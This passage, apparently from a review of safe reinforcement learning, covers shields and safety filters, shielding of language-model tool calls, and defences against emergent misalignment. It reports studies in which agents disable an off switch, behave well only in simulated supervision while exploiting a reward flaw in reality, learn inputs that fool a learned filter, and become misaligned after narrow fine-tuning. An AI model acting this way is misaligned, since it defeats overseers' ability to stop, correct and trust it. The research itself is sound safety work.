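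Developers also need a rule they can write down precisely, which can be difficult even for physical systems. They can't guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in a collision, because another driver might hit it. Krasowski's group notes that developers often settle for a weaker rule that exempts unavoidable accidents caused by others.

Finally, the shield has to observe the facts its rule depends on. A shield can stop a car from driving into a pedestrian that the car's sensors detect, but it can't help if the vision system fails to recognize the pedestrian. In the video game that Alshiekh's group used, the agent worked from screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. Könighofer and colleagues say that cautious shields are possible when part of the state is hidden, but computing them is much harder.

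### Language models and tool calls

Open-ended language tasks rarely meet these requirements. A language model's actions are words, and developers can easily block particular ones, but whether an answer is harmful depends on its overall meaning and how someone uses it. There is no precise rule for "never help anyone build a weapon", and no reliable model of what a reader will do with an answer. The user's purpose is also hidden. A novelist or a murderer could ask the same question about a poison. Developers can replace the formal rule with a learned classifier, but the shield will then allow harmful answers or block safe ones whenever the classifier misjudges them.

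Shielding is more practical when a language model acts through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or moving money. A tool call has a name and a set of arguments, so software can check it against a written rule before executing it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five language models on a benchmark for tool-using agents. The agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade without the shield, and none with it.

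The shield didn't significantly change how often the agents completed their tasks, as long as its feedback identified the broken rule and included a hint. Four of the five models completed more tasks with this feedback than with a simple refusal. The system can also search for a similar call that the rules allow, much as projection finds the nearest safe action.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a smaller test in which some episodes included attempts to manipulate the agent with injected text. No shielded episode reached the prohibited state, but according to the paper, the sample was too small to show that the shield was the cause. In a separate experiment, shielding added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

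Some rules for tools depend on information available only as ordinary text, such as whether a customer has agreed to a charge. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a second language model to turn the task description and text from tools into facts that a formal rule can refer to. The shield uses a game, as in Alshiekh's method, to work out which calls are unsafe, and can mask the tool names and arguments that would produce them. But if the second model misreads the text, the shield can correctly apply the rule to the wrong facts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which studies the limits of such systems, likewise offers strict enforcement only relative to fixed tests of whether a condition holds, and explicitly doesn't claim "universal semantic safety".

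## Whether the trained policy is safe without the constraint

A shielded agent can finish training without an accident even if its policy proposes an unsafe action at every step. Its safety record reflects the policy and the shield together, so it doesn't show how the policy would behave alone. That matters if the shield fails or someone runs the policy without it.

### What a shielded agent doesn't learn

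Suppose the delivery agent starts with an even chance of each route and trains behind a mask that allows only the slow one. Every trip earns 6, and the policy has no other allowed route to shift towards, so the policy-gradient update is zero. If someone removes the mask after a million safe deliveries, the agent will still take the fast route half the time. Replacement has the same problem because both proposals lead to the slow route and earn 6, which is known as action aliasing.

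An agent that never meets unsafe situations can't learn from them how to avoid them, which *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes as a dilemma. The shield also keeps the agent out of states just short of an accident, so it gets no practice at recovering.

The earlier remedy for aliasing, a penalty for interventions, makes the unsafe proposal worth less than the safe one, so training discourages it.

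### When something else changes the action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions differ from the ones they execute. Its model adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This function can describe a shield, a human with a stop button or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

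Whether a policy adapts to these changes depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the delivery agent first chooses a depot. From the northern depot, the fast route earns 10 and the slow route earns 6, but a supervisor replaces the fast route with the slow one nine times out of ten. An agent that goes north and proposes the fast route therefore earns 6.4 on average. The southern depot has no supervisor and a single route that earns 8. Four algorithms handle this choice differently:

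- **Q-learning** estimates the value of each executed action and assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step. It values the northern depot at 10, so the agent goes there and keeps proposing the fast route.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the next action will be the one the policy proposes. It also values the northern depot at 10.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action the agent actually executes next. It values the northern depot at 6.4, so the agent goes south. If the agent ever starts in the north, it still proposes the fast route.
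- **Direct reward maximization** compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour the best. This agent also goes south, but if a different proposal could get past the northern supervisor, it would learn to make it.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nothing altered the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

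They also tested the algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw for one extra point. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

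Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there without supervision. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved as intended in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their earning less reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

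The convergence proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and a perfect shield prevents this. If the northern supervisor always intervened, Q-learning would never update its estimate for the fast route. If that estimate started at 0, the agent would come to prefer the slow route and would look safe, but if it started at 20, the agent would propose the fast route forever.

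### Off switches and whisky

An operator who sometimes stops a robot during training doesn't want it to learn to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem, called safe interruptibility, in 2016. They showed that interruptions affect the policy that ordinary Sarsa eventually learns but not the one Q-learning does, and they described a modified Sarsa that is also unaffected.

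Jan Leike and colleagues later built two small grid worlds that test how agents respond to such changes. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random and the goal harder to reach. A good agent would leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky.

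Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on simplified versions of these worlds, and none of them both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The whisky and the supervisor both change the agent's actions, so an algorithm that ignores or plans around one does the same with the other.

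Leike's group had suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it learns about its current policy and still ignores the changes.

Developers can decide whether Q-learning accounts for changes to the agent's actions by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If they record the action the agent actually took when the supervisor stopped it, Q-learning ignores the supervisor. This works only if the change depends just on the state and the policy's choice in that state, so it would not cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

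Developers who train an agent under a shield face the same choice, and neither option makes the policy safe by itself. If they record the proposed action, the agent learns to earn as much reward as it can with the shield in place, which is the setup Oh's group analysed in their theorem. The agent may then depend on the shield's corrections. If they record the executed action, Q-learning trains the agent toward the policy that would earn the most reward with no shield. That policy is safe only if unsafe actions already lead to less total reward than safe ones. The delivery agent's reward doesn't meet this condition, so without the shield the agent would drive past the school.

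### Switching the shield off

Several groups have trained agents with a shield and then removed it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation, such as reaching an exit while avoiding moving robots. In two versions of the experiment, the researchers kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. They then switched it off at once in one version, and in the other applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

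| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose shield was switched off suddenly was still about half as likely to break the rules as one that had never had a shield. It had already found routes to the goal, so it had less need to explore. Removing the shield gradually worked far better because the agent occasionally experienced the results of unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them.

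In three of the six tasks, the agent lost 1,000 points for failing, so the reward taught it to be safe once the shield lapsed. The delivery agent would instead learn to be unsafe, because each time its shield lapsed, it would receive a reward of 10 for taking the fast route and would then propose that route more often.

Rare dangers are also hard to learn this way. In one task, Carr and colleagues found that the shield mostly blocked actions with a very low chance of causing a collision. An unshielded agent that took those actions seldom collided, and it earned almost as much reward as a shielded one.

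A driving experiment shows that training with a filter can leave the policy less safe than training without one. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained two simulated cars, one with a filter and one without, to follow a curved road with stationary pedestrians on it. The filter corrected the steering whenever the car was about to get too close to a pedestrian. Both cars lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but the car with the filter hit one only three times during training, so it almost never received that penalty.

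With the filter on, neither car hit anyone in 200 test episodes. With the filter off, the car that had trained with it hit a pedestrian in 44 percent of episodes, compared with 8.5 percent for the car that had trained without it. When the researchers shifted the pedestrians' positions slightly, the rates rose to 60 and 34 percent. They trained only one car of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but it is large and fits the explanation that the filter prevented the experience from which the other car had learned.

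In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight. Each time the safety filter corrected the drone, they subtracted a penalty of α times the squared size of the correction from its reward. The drone could earn at most 250 for following the path. The table shows its average return, excluding the penalty, with and without the filter.

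| Penalty weight α | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With small weights, the drone relied so heavily on the filter that it could barely follow the path without it. The weight that gave the best return with the filter gave one of the worst without it. Developers who test only the combined system could easily choose that weight without noticing the dependence.

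The larger weights removed most of this dependence but didn't make the policy safe. The drone had to stay inside a space 5 percent smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path perfectly meant breaking a limit. Every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, though less often with larger penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with penalties.

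### Teaching the policy to manage alone

The size of a correction is a poor measure of danger, because a small turn of the wheel might prevent a crash while a large one might only keep a car away from an empty kerb. Sun and colleagues instead measure how much danger the correction averted. Their method, S-3PO, uses a model of the robot to predict the next state under both the action the policy proposed and the action the filter substituted. It scores the danger of each predicted state, and the difference is the imagined cost.

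Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle, and the danger score is 0.5 minus its distance in metres. The proposed action would bring the robot to 0.2 metres, giving a score of 0.3. The filter's action keeps it at 0.5 metres, giving a score of 0. The imagined cost is therefore 0.3, although the robot never came too close. The scores in S-3PO also account for how quickly the danger is changing.

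S-3PO then trains the policy to reduce the largest imagined cost in each episode to zero, using a trust-region update like CPO's. Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy starts from a safe state and has no imagined cost at any point, it follows the same path without the filter and never breaks the limit. Removing the filter makes no difference because it never changes anything along that path.

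The proof assumes an exact model and an environment with no randomness. It also requires zero imagined cost on every path, but training controls only the expected value. When the policy ran without the filter on simulated robots, its average cost was close to zero. On the one task where the researchers compared imagined cost with a cost based on the size of the correction, imagined cost led to fewer violations.

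A simpler idea is to train a network to copy the filter's safe actions. Cao and Borrelli tried this in their racing simulator. Their expert driver broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes, but in none once they added a filter. A network trained to imitate the filtered expert still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes. A network rarely copies its examples exactly, and the imitation loss penalizes an error towards the edge of the track the same as an equal error away from it.

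Their interleaved method, which adds separate safety steps to training, did better. In four of its six training runs, the final policy had no violations in 120 episodes without a filter. The other two policies had two and five violations. Since the runs differed only in their random seeds, developers can't assume that a procedure will produce a safe policy again because it did so once.

Cao and Borrelli also applied the method to a simpler control problem, in which the controller plans 20 moves ahead. In about 70 percent of training states, a plan that ignored the limits would have been unsafe. Interleaving reduced the share of episodes with violations from 58 percent to 1 percent or less. But when they changed the task so that only 1.5 percent of states needed a correction, extra safety steps stopped bringing the policy closer to the best safe one. As in racing, each step mostly affected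 states that needed no correction, so the policy had trouble learning a rule that seldom applied.

All of these methods turn the filter's judgments into a penalty, cost or safety loss that the learner is trained to reduce. So even when developers start with a shield, they generally have to build safety into what the policy learns if it is to be safe without the shield.

### Keeping the filter in place

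One reply is that developers should never remove the filter, so the policy's behaviour without it doesn't matter. On this view, relying on the filter is no worse than a driver relying on brakes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They trained four-legged robots to race past an opponent to a touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The robots trained with a learned safety filter and kept the same filter for matches.

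These robots won 76.5 percent of their simulated matches, compared with between 37 and 56 percent for eight alternatives. Four of the alternatives trained without the filter and received it only afterwards. Adding it raised their share of matches without a violation by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter afterwards lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 points. The robots kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

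The drone results also support training a policy with a filter if it will be used with one. A drone trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222 when flying without a filter but only 200 when the filter was correcting it.

Even with the filter on, the robots that had trained with it still had a violation in one in ten simulated matches, because the filter is a learned approximation. Wu and colleagues did not test those robots with the filter off, so their results don't show how much the policies depended on it.

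An agent that learns to work well with a filter may also learn to exploit its mistakes. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. Whenever a blocked action would earn a high reward, an agent trained with the filter has an incentive to find a proposal that the filter wrongly accepts. A filter based on a verified model makes fewer mistakes that an agent could exploit, but developers can rarely build one for complicated tasks.

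Sun and colleagues point out that a filter may also need a detailed simulation of the environment, which can take too much computation to run during deployment. Carr and colleagues note that a shield can be too cautious, and that a policy is easier to verify formally without one. Developers who can keep the filter can still penalize interventions during training so that the policy needs it less. They can also test the policy alone in a simulator to learn how much protection they would lose if the filter failed.

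### Hard constraints in Claude's constitution

Developers can also train a language model to follow a safety rule as its own, with no separate filter. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes how they should behave. A new version, released in January 2026, relies mostly on Claude's judgment but also contains a few "hard constraints", fixed rules against especially high-stakes behaviour. One of them is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

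A rule of this kind limits what Claude itself does, whereas a goal of preventing bioweapons attacks could justify deceiving a user or breaking into a laboratory's computers to stop one. Claude can always obey the rule by refusing. A large enough benefit could outweigh a fixed penalty, but not the rule. In these respects a hard constraint resembles a shield.

According to Fortune, Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to critique and revise its own answers. This changes the model's parameters and makes forbidden answers less likely, but the model can still produce them. It learns only a tendency to follow the constraint, even though the constraint is written as absolute.

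This training avoids the main weakness of learning behind a shield. Claude can draft a harmful answer, criticize it and learn from the correction without any user seeing the draft, much as S-3PO learns from imagined violations. But S-3PO calculates danger from a model of the robot, whereas Claude has to interpret a written principle and may misjudge whether an answer breaks it.

Training also provides little information about very rare failures. Suppose a model would give a forbidden answer to one in a million prompts of a certain kind. If training includes 100,000 prompts of that kind, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the failure occurs even once and can be corrected.

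According to Anthropic, firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but a model can follow them too rigidly or apply them badly in situations that nobody anticipated. The company therefore explains its reasons to Claude, hoping that it will apply broad principles sensibly in new situations. Some critics prefer to train models simply to follow instructions. They argue that a model with long-term goals, even one with hard constraints, could more easily conclude that it should subvert human oversight for the greater good.

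Developers can test how well a model has learned a hard constraint, but no test can establish that the model will never break it. If a model answered a million randomly chosen prompts without a violation, developers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about three in a million, though only for prompts like those in the test.

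## Whether safety holds in new situations

How safe a policy remains in situations it wasn't tested in depends on what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can differ from training: the states an agent starts in, what it observes, how its chosen actions turn into executed ones, how the environment responds, and the reward. For safety, the cost must be added to this list. In the benchmarks and experiments the paper examines, the ranking of learning methods changed with the kind of shift, and no method did best under every kind. Evidence that a policy withstands one kind of shift is therefore not evidence that it withstands another.

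### Unseen cases of the same kind

In the mildest case, the policy meets new examples from the same distribution as its training data. Suppose a developer runs a finished chatbot on 1,000 random prompts, scores how unsafe each answer is from 0 to 1, and gets an average of 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ, where n is the number of prompts. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.039, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true average is below about 0.06.

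This calculation doesn't depend on how the developer trained the chatbot, so a fixed penalty, a multiplier and a projected update all get the same margin. But the developer has to choose the chatbot before drawing the prompts. If training used those same prompts to pick the best of a million candidate policies, the winner may have done well on them by luck. A bound that covers all million candidates at once requires a δ a million times smaller, which raises the margin to 0.092 and the bound to about 0.11. Neural networks have far more than a million possible settings, so theorists replace the count with measures of how flexibly a network can fit data. For large networks, the resulting bounds are often too loose to use.

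In 2020, Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro, who also helped prove the zero-gap theorem, extended probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to problems with constraints. In ordinary PAC learning, a learner with enough samples gets within ε of the best possible loss with probability at least 1 − δ. The constrained version also requires every constraint to hold on the true distribution to within ε. Chamon and Ribeiro proved that any class of models learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable in the constrained sense, by minimizing the loss on the samples while meeting the constraints on those samples.

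That leaves an excess of up to ε, which matters because constrained training tends to finish right at its budget. A policy with a training cost of exactly 0.05 may well have a slightly higher true cost. A fixed penalty that happens to be too strong leaves some slack to absorb the error. Developers who use a budget can get the same protection by training to a stricter one. With the margin of 0.039 from the chatbot example, they would have to aim for 0.011 to be confident that the true cost is at most 0.05.

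Andrew Cotter and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019. They train the model on one dataset and update the multipliers on another. Suppose a network memorizes safe answers to all its training prompts. It then shows no safety violations in training, so an ordinary multiplier falls to zero even if the network answers new prompts unsafely. A multiplier updated on held-out prompts would keep rising in that case. The network could still overfit the held-out prompts, but only through the values of a few multipliers. Developers can also use held-out data to choose a fixed weight.

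Ramirez and colleagues count this among the few methods aimed directly at the problem. They hold that neither approach, constraints or penalties, necessarily generalizes better, which seems right for new cases of the same kind.

### Different starting points and different hazards

An average budget depends on how often each starting state occurs. In the earlier example with two depots, moving all the parcels to the northern one doubled the average cost of an unchanged policy. Developers can guard against this within the objective by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst cases. In *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tried such a limit on simulated drones, using the worst quarter of states. If the average over that quarter is within the limit, the overall average stays within it under any shift that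 makes no state more than four times as common.

For the delivery agent, the corresponding rule requires the worse of its two depots to average no more than 0.25. The agent then takes the fast route on a quarter of trips from each depot, so it stays within budget even if every parcel comes from the north. The extra reward from fast trips drops from 1 per delivery to 0.75.

A shield doesn't depend on these frequencies, because it applies its rule in every state. But it must start in a safe state, since no shield can save the cart from the earlier example if it is already moving in cell 5.

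Both families fail on new hazards. In the town with the level crossing, neither a penalty for passing schools nor a shield that blocks the school gate will keep the delivery agent off the tracks. A shield is quicker to update, because developers can install a rule for level crossings the same day they write it, whereas a new penalty has no effect until they retrain the policy.

### Changed dynamics

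A policy can also become unsafe because its actions have different results than before, for instance because a road is wet. A robust CMDP prepares for this by replacing the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of models that developers consider possible. The policy has to meet its budget under every one:

maximize min over P in 𝒫 of J_R(π, P), subject to J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫

Suppose traffic sometimes sends the delivery agent round the block and past the school a second time, and developers know only that this happens on between 0 and 25 percent of fast trips. A fast trip then costs between 1 and 1.25 on average. To keep the average cost per delivery within 0.25 in the worst case, the agent can take the fast route on only 20 percent of deliveries. If the detours don't affect the reward, its average reward falls from 7 to 6.8. If roadworks later raise the chance of a detour to 60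 percent, the average cost rises to 0.32, which exceeds the limit because the guarantee only covered chances of up to 25 percent.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield on the same idea. They used samples of what happened after each action to estimate a range for each transition probability, wide enough that all the true probabilities lie within their ranges with a stated confidence. For each state, they then calculated an upper bound on the risk of breaking the safety rule if the agent acts as carefully as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst those ranges allow.

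The ranges matter when data are scarce. Suppose an action causes an accident 4 percent of the time and the developers will accept at most 2 percent. In 50 trials, the chance of seeing no accident is about 13 percent, and a shield that uses the observed frequency would then treat the action as perfectly safe. A 95 percent confidence range would reach about 6 percent, so a robust shield would block the action. Hamel-De le Court's group found in experiments that shields built on point estimates can violate the safety requirement.

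Their shield also fixes a flaw in the threshold shields described earlier, which could allow a 10 percent risk at every step. It keeps a running budget for the probability of an accident. An agent with a total budget of 10 percent can take an action with a 10 percent risk once. If nothing goes wrong, its remaining budget is zero, and the shield then allows only actions with no risk.

They prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for every model in the set and, under mild conditions, that the shield allows every such policy. Because the adversary may pick different probabilities at each step, the guarantee also covers dynamics that keep changing, but only within the ranges. More data can make this limit worse, because the ranges shrink around the environment that produced the samples. Ranges estimated from thousands of runs on a dry track may exclude the dynamics of a wet one. Developers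 who expect the track to get wet have to widen the ranges on purpose and accept less reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that other researchers have extended Lagrangian methods to robust CMDPs, and that these extensions often work well in practice but don't guarantee safety throughout training. So methods in either family can use the set of models to protect against changed dynamics.

### Trained policies under new conditions

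Most trained policies come with no such set, so we can only learn from experiments how they behave in new situations. Kushwaha and Biron trained drones to follow a path and penalized actions that a simple model predicted would not bring the drone back towards the path quickly enough. This is a penalty for instability rather than a safety cost, but they counted leaving the permitted space as a failure. On one task, a vertical circle whose top touched the height limit, drones trained with the penalty failed in 8 percent of test episodes, compared with 19 percent for drones trained without it and 12 percent for a third design that added learned corrections to a fixed controller.

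The researchers then changed the drones' mass and inertia and added wind, without retraining. Extra weight and downward wind prevented most failures by keeping the drones away from the height limit. When the drones were 5 percent lighter, every design often flew too high. The penalty version failed in 64 percent of episodes, and the fixed controller with corrections failed in 43 percent. One of the other designs had trained on randomly varied masses, but only within 3 percent of normal, so the 5 percent reduction was outside its training range too.

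Policies trained with the penalty did not carry over to new conditions, but the penalty did better when the researchers trained new policies for each condition. They scaled the drones' control authority to between 0.35 and 2 times its normal value and kept the penalty settings the same. The penalty raised the average return in all seven combinations of task and scale. With the least control authority, drones trained without the penalty failed in 82 and 88 percent of episodes on the two tasks, while those trained with it failed in 1 and 20 percent.

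Learned policies don't always do worse than fixed rules when conditions change. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to decide how many copies of a web service to run. Each copy cost money, and the agents received a fixed penalty whenever the service became too slow or returned too many errors. The researchers trained the agents on randomly drifting traffic, then tested them on five other traffic patterns without retraining. They compared the agents with a standard rule that adds or removes copies to keep processors about 70 percent busy. The table shows violations for the rule and for two of the six learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

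| Traffic | Fixed rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting (as in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady growth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

The agents kept their safety record on three of the new patterns and beat the rule on random bursts. They averaged slightly more violations on the sudden spike, though results there varied a lot between training runs. Some of the weaker algorithms recorded more violations than the 240 steps in an evaluation run, so the figures are better read as relative scores. The agents also ran more copies than the rule, at higher cost. This spare capacity explains their advantage on bursts at least as well as the penalties do, and a rule with a target below 70 percent would also have had more of it.

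### When the filter causes the shift

A safety filter can itself put a policy in situations it never trained for. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied robot arms that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations, which were recorded without a filter running. Once a filter steers the arm around a moving obstacle, the arm ends up in positions that appear in none of the demonstrations, and the policy's next action can be almost arbitrary.

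Their alternative slows or stops the arm along the path it already intended to take. To decide when to brake, the filter works out everywhere nearby objects could be by the time the arm has stopped. Suppose a person's hand appears to be 40 cm away, the measurement may be off by 2 cm, the hand can move at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm needs a tenth of a second to stop. The hand could then be as close as 22 cm, so the arm has to stop before it has moved that far. A filter like this tolerates observation errors up to the bound its designers assumed, here 2 cm, but it will brake too late if the measurement is off by 30 cm.

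The researchers also left speed out of the policy's observations so that a slow or stationary arm wouldn't produce unfamiliar inputs. The table gives success rates over 100 simulated attempts at each of three tasks, with an object moving across the tabletop.

| | Lifting a block | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
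| Barrier filter, which steers away | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking filter, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Braking filter, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Most of the loss under the braking filter came from the new controller it requires, which averaged only 70 percent with its safety checks off. The gap between 4 percent and about 70 percent comes from the states each filter leads to. It can't be due to where the constraint is, because all three filters sit between the policy and the motors. Braking also relies on a standstill being safe, which is true of an arm on a table but not of a drone in the air.

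The barrier filter kept the robot safe but stopped it from completing its task. The danger is greater if the filter later fails, because the policy must then act from a position it has never seen. This is the reverse of removing a shield that was present in training.

### Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Training a language model on a small amount of data about one topic can change its behaviour on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a chatbot sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for any safety constraint because the harm appears in situations that the fine-tuning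 data don't contain.

The rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or thresholds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why models seemed to recover after a few good examples. Comparisons within a single experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rates from different experiments.

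Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, made such a comparison. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in four fields and tested four defences:

- a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the fine-tuning data;
- a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations;
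- SafeLoRA, which takes the difference between the weights of the chat model and those of its untuned base version as the direction of safety, and projects parts of the fine-tuned change onto it;
- mixing in ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data, equal to 5 percent of the dataset.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
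|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Activation-distance penalty | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.2 | 19.7 | 5.8 | 15.6 |
| Harmless data mixed in | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The KL penalty and the harmless data also removed over 90 percent of the misalignment in a model with 32 billion parameters. An ideal defence would prevent this wider damage but still let the model learn its narrow task, even a bad one such as giving bad medical advice. With harmless data mixed in, the 7-billion-parameter model gave bad medical advice as often as with no defence (52 percent). The KL penalty and SafeLoRA hindered that learning, reducing the rate to 36 and 33 percent.

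The difference was larger on a harmless task, arithmetic with the operators swapped (for example, + means ×). After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30 to 38 percent of these problems right, and SafeLoRA and the mixed-in data made little difference. Under the KL penalty, it got at most 1 percent right. The penalty discourages every change in the model's answers, and the original model assigned a very low probability to each right answer. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm. Mixing in data raised the share of incoherent answers in the security test from 19 to 26 percent.

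These results don't establish that safety constraints work better in the objective than in the update rule. Mixing in data and the two penalties all add a term to the objective, but one of these three methods had almost no effect. SafeLoRA projects only once, after training, so it doesn't represent methods such as SafeGrad, which correct every update, well. The methods also rely on different assumptions about where safety resides: in the model's outputs, in its activations as a whole, or in one direction among its weights. The results suggest that the first assumption was better than the other two.

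Kaczér and colleagues also report that Edward Turner's group found a weakness in the KL penalty. A model trained with the penalty learned only the narrow task, but it became broadly misaligned after very little further training without the penalty.

Limiting how a model is trained can help prevent misalignment, even if the limit has no safety content. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The models typically learned their task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. Where developers couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

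Kaczér's group had suggested aiming the penalty specifically at misalignment, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did something close to that in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to compare a model before and after it became misaligned. They picked 20 changed features that passed a causal test, in which strengthening the features made the original model misaligned and reversing the change repaired the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on moving these features in the harmful direction. If a harmful feature has a value of 0.4 in the original model, a value of 0.3 adds no penalty and a value of 0.6 adds 0.2², or 0.04, before weighting.

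Across six fields, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent. The trade-off was better than with a KL penalty. Penalizing randomly chosen features gave little or no protection, so the choice of features mattered, which is consistent with the failure of the general activation penalty. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently because the model came to rely on other features in the same layer that had the same effect. Adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

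*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether it matters where a constraint is applied. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a model the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The differences in its activations defined a subspace, a small set of directions that represents who is speaking. Nadaf then tried removing this subspace from the activations or from the gradients during fine-tuning. Removing it from the activations on every pass through the model reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing it from the gradients left the rate at 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent in the matching control.

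A likely reason is that the reckless persona was in the model before fine-tuning. Restricting the gradient stops training from writing along those directions, but changes elsewhere in the network can still activate the persona. Where the restriction is applied therefore matters here, though this comparison is between two hard restrictions, not a restriction and a penalty. The restriction that worked also removed the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn, and the evidence comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

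## Whether staying close to a reference model prevents reward hacking

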